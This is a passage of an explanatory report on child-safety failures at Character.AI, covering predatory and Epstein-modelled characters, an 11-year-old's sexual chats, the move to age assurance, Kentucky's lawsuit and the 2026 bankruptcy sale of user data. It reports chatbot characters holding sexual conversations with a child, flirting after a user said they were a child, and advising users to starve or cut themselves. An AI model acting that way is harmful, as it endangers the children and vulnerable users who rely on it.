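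Searches for "little boy" and "little girl" turned up characters modelled on young children. Seigfried-Spellar had worried that offenders might use chatbots to improve their technique. With these characters, an offender could have played the adult himself. The researchers flagged the characters for further work but did not test them.

Adults wrote the child's side of all these chats, but The Washington Post's December 2025 report on "R", an 11-year-old girl, is about a real child. The AI Incident Database's editors later added the report to Incident 900. R's mother discovered that her daughter had been having sexual conversations with characters, including one called "Mafia Husband". Mafia romances are a common genre on the site, and the name contains nothing that a blocklist would flag.

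R was also two years below the minimum age, which Character.AI could not enforce by asking users for their birthdates. R's case shows that the problem was not confined to adults running tests, though one family's experience can't show how many children had similar chats.

### Characters that a keyword search could find

Some characters that reporters found later were much easier to detect than Mafia Husband. In October 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, reported on "Bestie Epstein", a character modelled on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier who sexually abused girls. Users had held almost 3,000 conversations with it. When the reporter claimed to be a child, the character toned down its sexual talk but kept flirting. Futurism reported on Epstein characters again in 2026.

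Epstein is a common surname, so a blocklist would have to send profiles with that name to a reviewer, who could recognise this one in a few seconds.

Futurism's reporting on school-shooter characters supports the same conclusion. Futurism described these characters in December 2024, in the article behind Incident 899, and found more in March 2026 with a keyword search. They are unrelated to grooming, but they had to pass the same screening of profiles. A reporter could find a forbidden type of character by typing a word into the site's search box, so the company can too.

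The characters found in 2026 may have been new copies, which would mean the company had removed the old ones but had not stopped users from making more. These reports show that such characters were still available more than a year after the company had promised to improve its blocklists, but not how common they were.

### The end of open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. It first limited them to two hours a day, then cut this to zero by 25 November, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. The company was under pressure from several lawsuits, and Fortune (2025) reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was looking into how chatbots from seven companies affected children.

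This went much further than another filter would have. Users the site recognised as teenagers could no longer chat with later characters like Anderley, whatever the characters' profiles contained. But predatory characters could stay on the site for adults, so minors' safety now depended almost entirely on whether the platform could identify them as minors.

The company therefore adopted age assurance for the first time. It combined its own model for estimating users' ages with tools from outside firms, and kept facial recognition and identity documents as a fallback. This was an improvement on accepting whatever birthdate a user typed in. But checking ages also became harder, because minors now had a strong reason to lie. A 15-year-old who gave her true age could previously chat with some restrictions, but after the change she would lose access to the site's main feature.

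Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* quotes Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing the company, calling the decision "a step in the right direction" and saying that in 30 years of litigation he had never seen a company take responsibility in this way. He added that chatbot developers still had to answer for what they had already done. Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, described the decision as part of a tradition of self-regulation and compared it with the film and video-game industries. The company, as Giella reported in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, called the steps "extraordinary" and in many respects more conservative than its peers'.

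Farley's comparison also suggests that the main weakness of a voluntary rule is that the company can drop it. No regulator had approved the age checks or set a standard for their accuracy.

Minors also kept access to other features, including Stories, in which they choose and set up scenarios for characters to act out. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that these scenarios include explicit and romantic relationships and violence. Stories is probably less suited to grooming than free conversation, because a format built on choices gives a character less opportunity to draw a lonely girl into confiding in it, but explicit scenarios are still unsuitable for a 13-year-old.

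### Kentucky's lawsuit and the number of minors

Kentucky sued Character.AI and its two founders on 8 January 2026, about six weeks after open-ended chat had ended for minors. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the new restriction applies only to users who report being under 18, and that children can still easily get into open-ended chats with a false birthdate or other workarounds. If so, the age-estimation model had little effect. The company said it had put age assurance in place. Repeating ParentsTogether Action's test with decoy children who claim to be adults would help show whether minors can still get in.

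The state blacked out many details in the January version and filed an unredacted one on 7 October. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes several of the newly public examples, which Kentucky dates to 2025. Kentucky alleges that one character advised a user to starve for a week or two and that another suggested new places to cut. These examples concern self-harm, so they add little to the evidence on grooming. Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear and that the state did not give every user's age, although it alleges that at least some were children.

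Users had created more than 21.6 million US accounts on Character.AI by 13 March 2025, and more than 2.1 million of these had a declared age under 18, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a blog post about a court notice that a group of states filed in October 2026. The post reports that the states took the figures from Kentucky's complaint, which relied on the company's own records. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) gives matching rounded totals.

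By that count, minors held about 10% of the accounts. Their share of the people using the site at any one time may have been different, because one person can open several accounts and many of these were probably dormant. The 10% figure is also very likely too low as a share of accounts, because teenagers had much more reason to claim to be adults than adults had to claim to be 15. The states likewise wrote in their notice that the lack of adequate checks from 2022 through 2025 had probably caused the company to misclassify "significant under-18 user data" as adult data.

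The undercount could be large. If one in ten of the 19.5 million accounts with an adult birthdate belonged to a minor, a rate invented for illustration, that would add 1.95 million accounts to the minors' total and nearly double their share, to 19%.

At the same invented rate, an age-estimation model that correctly identified 80% of those hidden minors would still classify 390,000 of their accounts as adult. If it also misclassified 5% of the real adults as minors, almost 880,000 adult accounts would lose open-ended chat unless their owners proved their age. A company can catch more minors by lowering the threshold at which the model flags an account, but it then has to ask more adults for a face scan or an identity document, and some of them will leave.

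### The bankruptcy and the states' demands

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, five days after Kentucky's unredacted filing. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets under a court's supervision. Character.AI cited high costs and potential litigation liabilities, and it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Losses on that scale would have been a serious problem even without the lawsuits, so child safety alone doesn't explain the bankruptcy.

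Disney was the first bidder, offering $20 million to license some of the company's technology and other intellectual property. About a year earlier, Disney had demanded that Character.AI remove all Disney characters, complaining that the site's chatbots were in some cases "sexually exploitive" and dangerous to children. Its bid did not include the consumer app, so someone else would have to take over the site and its safeguards.

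Two days after the bankruptcy filing, 40 attorneys general, from 39 states and the District of Columbia, submitted the notice that contains the account figures. They wanted any buyer to use age assurance that did not rely only on self-declared birthdates, and to restrict minors' open-ended chats. They also asked for limits on using chats to train models, and for all users to be able to delete their data before a sale. The states had tried to negotiate terms with the company before it went bankrupt but reached no agreement.

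The company had already introduced versions of the first two measures, but the states complained that nothing required it to keep them. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes the limits on minors as incomplete and voluntary, and warns that users could get around them or a future owner could reverse them. The risk of reversal is serious because a new owner that has paid millions for a loss-making site will need revenue, and teenagers were a substantial part of its audience.

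Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the company's 48-page draft contract for bidders left out all nine conditions the states had demanded. A judge could still impose some of them in the order approving the sale.

On 14 November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, an entity formed the day before, as the opening bidder for the app. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and would assume certain liabilities, according to court filings cited in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). The agreement did not require the buyer to keep existing privacy protections.

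Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's financial backer secret. According to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the judge let the bid proceed on condition that the company name the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. By then the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general, who asked the court to reject the proposed terms, or at least to exclude children's conversations from any sale.

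Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December, but at a much higher price. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), puts the winning bid at more than $32 million. The News International reports that $24.7 million of it is cash. Disney won its licence for $20 million.

Character.AI also announced that it would not transfer under-18 users' accounts or associated data to Smirks and Pangs. On its face, this meets the states' most urgent demand. How much it protects minors depends on how the company identifies their accounts, which it did not explain in the announcement. If it goes by declared birthdates, the accounts of all children who claimed to be adults will be transferred. The age-estimation model may identify some of these children, but it will miss others.

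The company's wording may also fail to cover chats by users who have since turned 18. A girl who was 16 when Futurism ran its test in November 2024 is now 18, so her account no longer belongs to an under-18 user, but it may contain everything she told a character at 16. The states had objected specifically to selling chats that users "created when they were minors", which would include hers.

The company says the buyer is committed to maintaining its "high safety and privacy standards". The announcement does not mention age assurance or the restriction on minors' chats. As of 5 December 2026, the sale needed approval from Judge Brendan Shannon, who had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The company expected to complete the sale around the end of the month.
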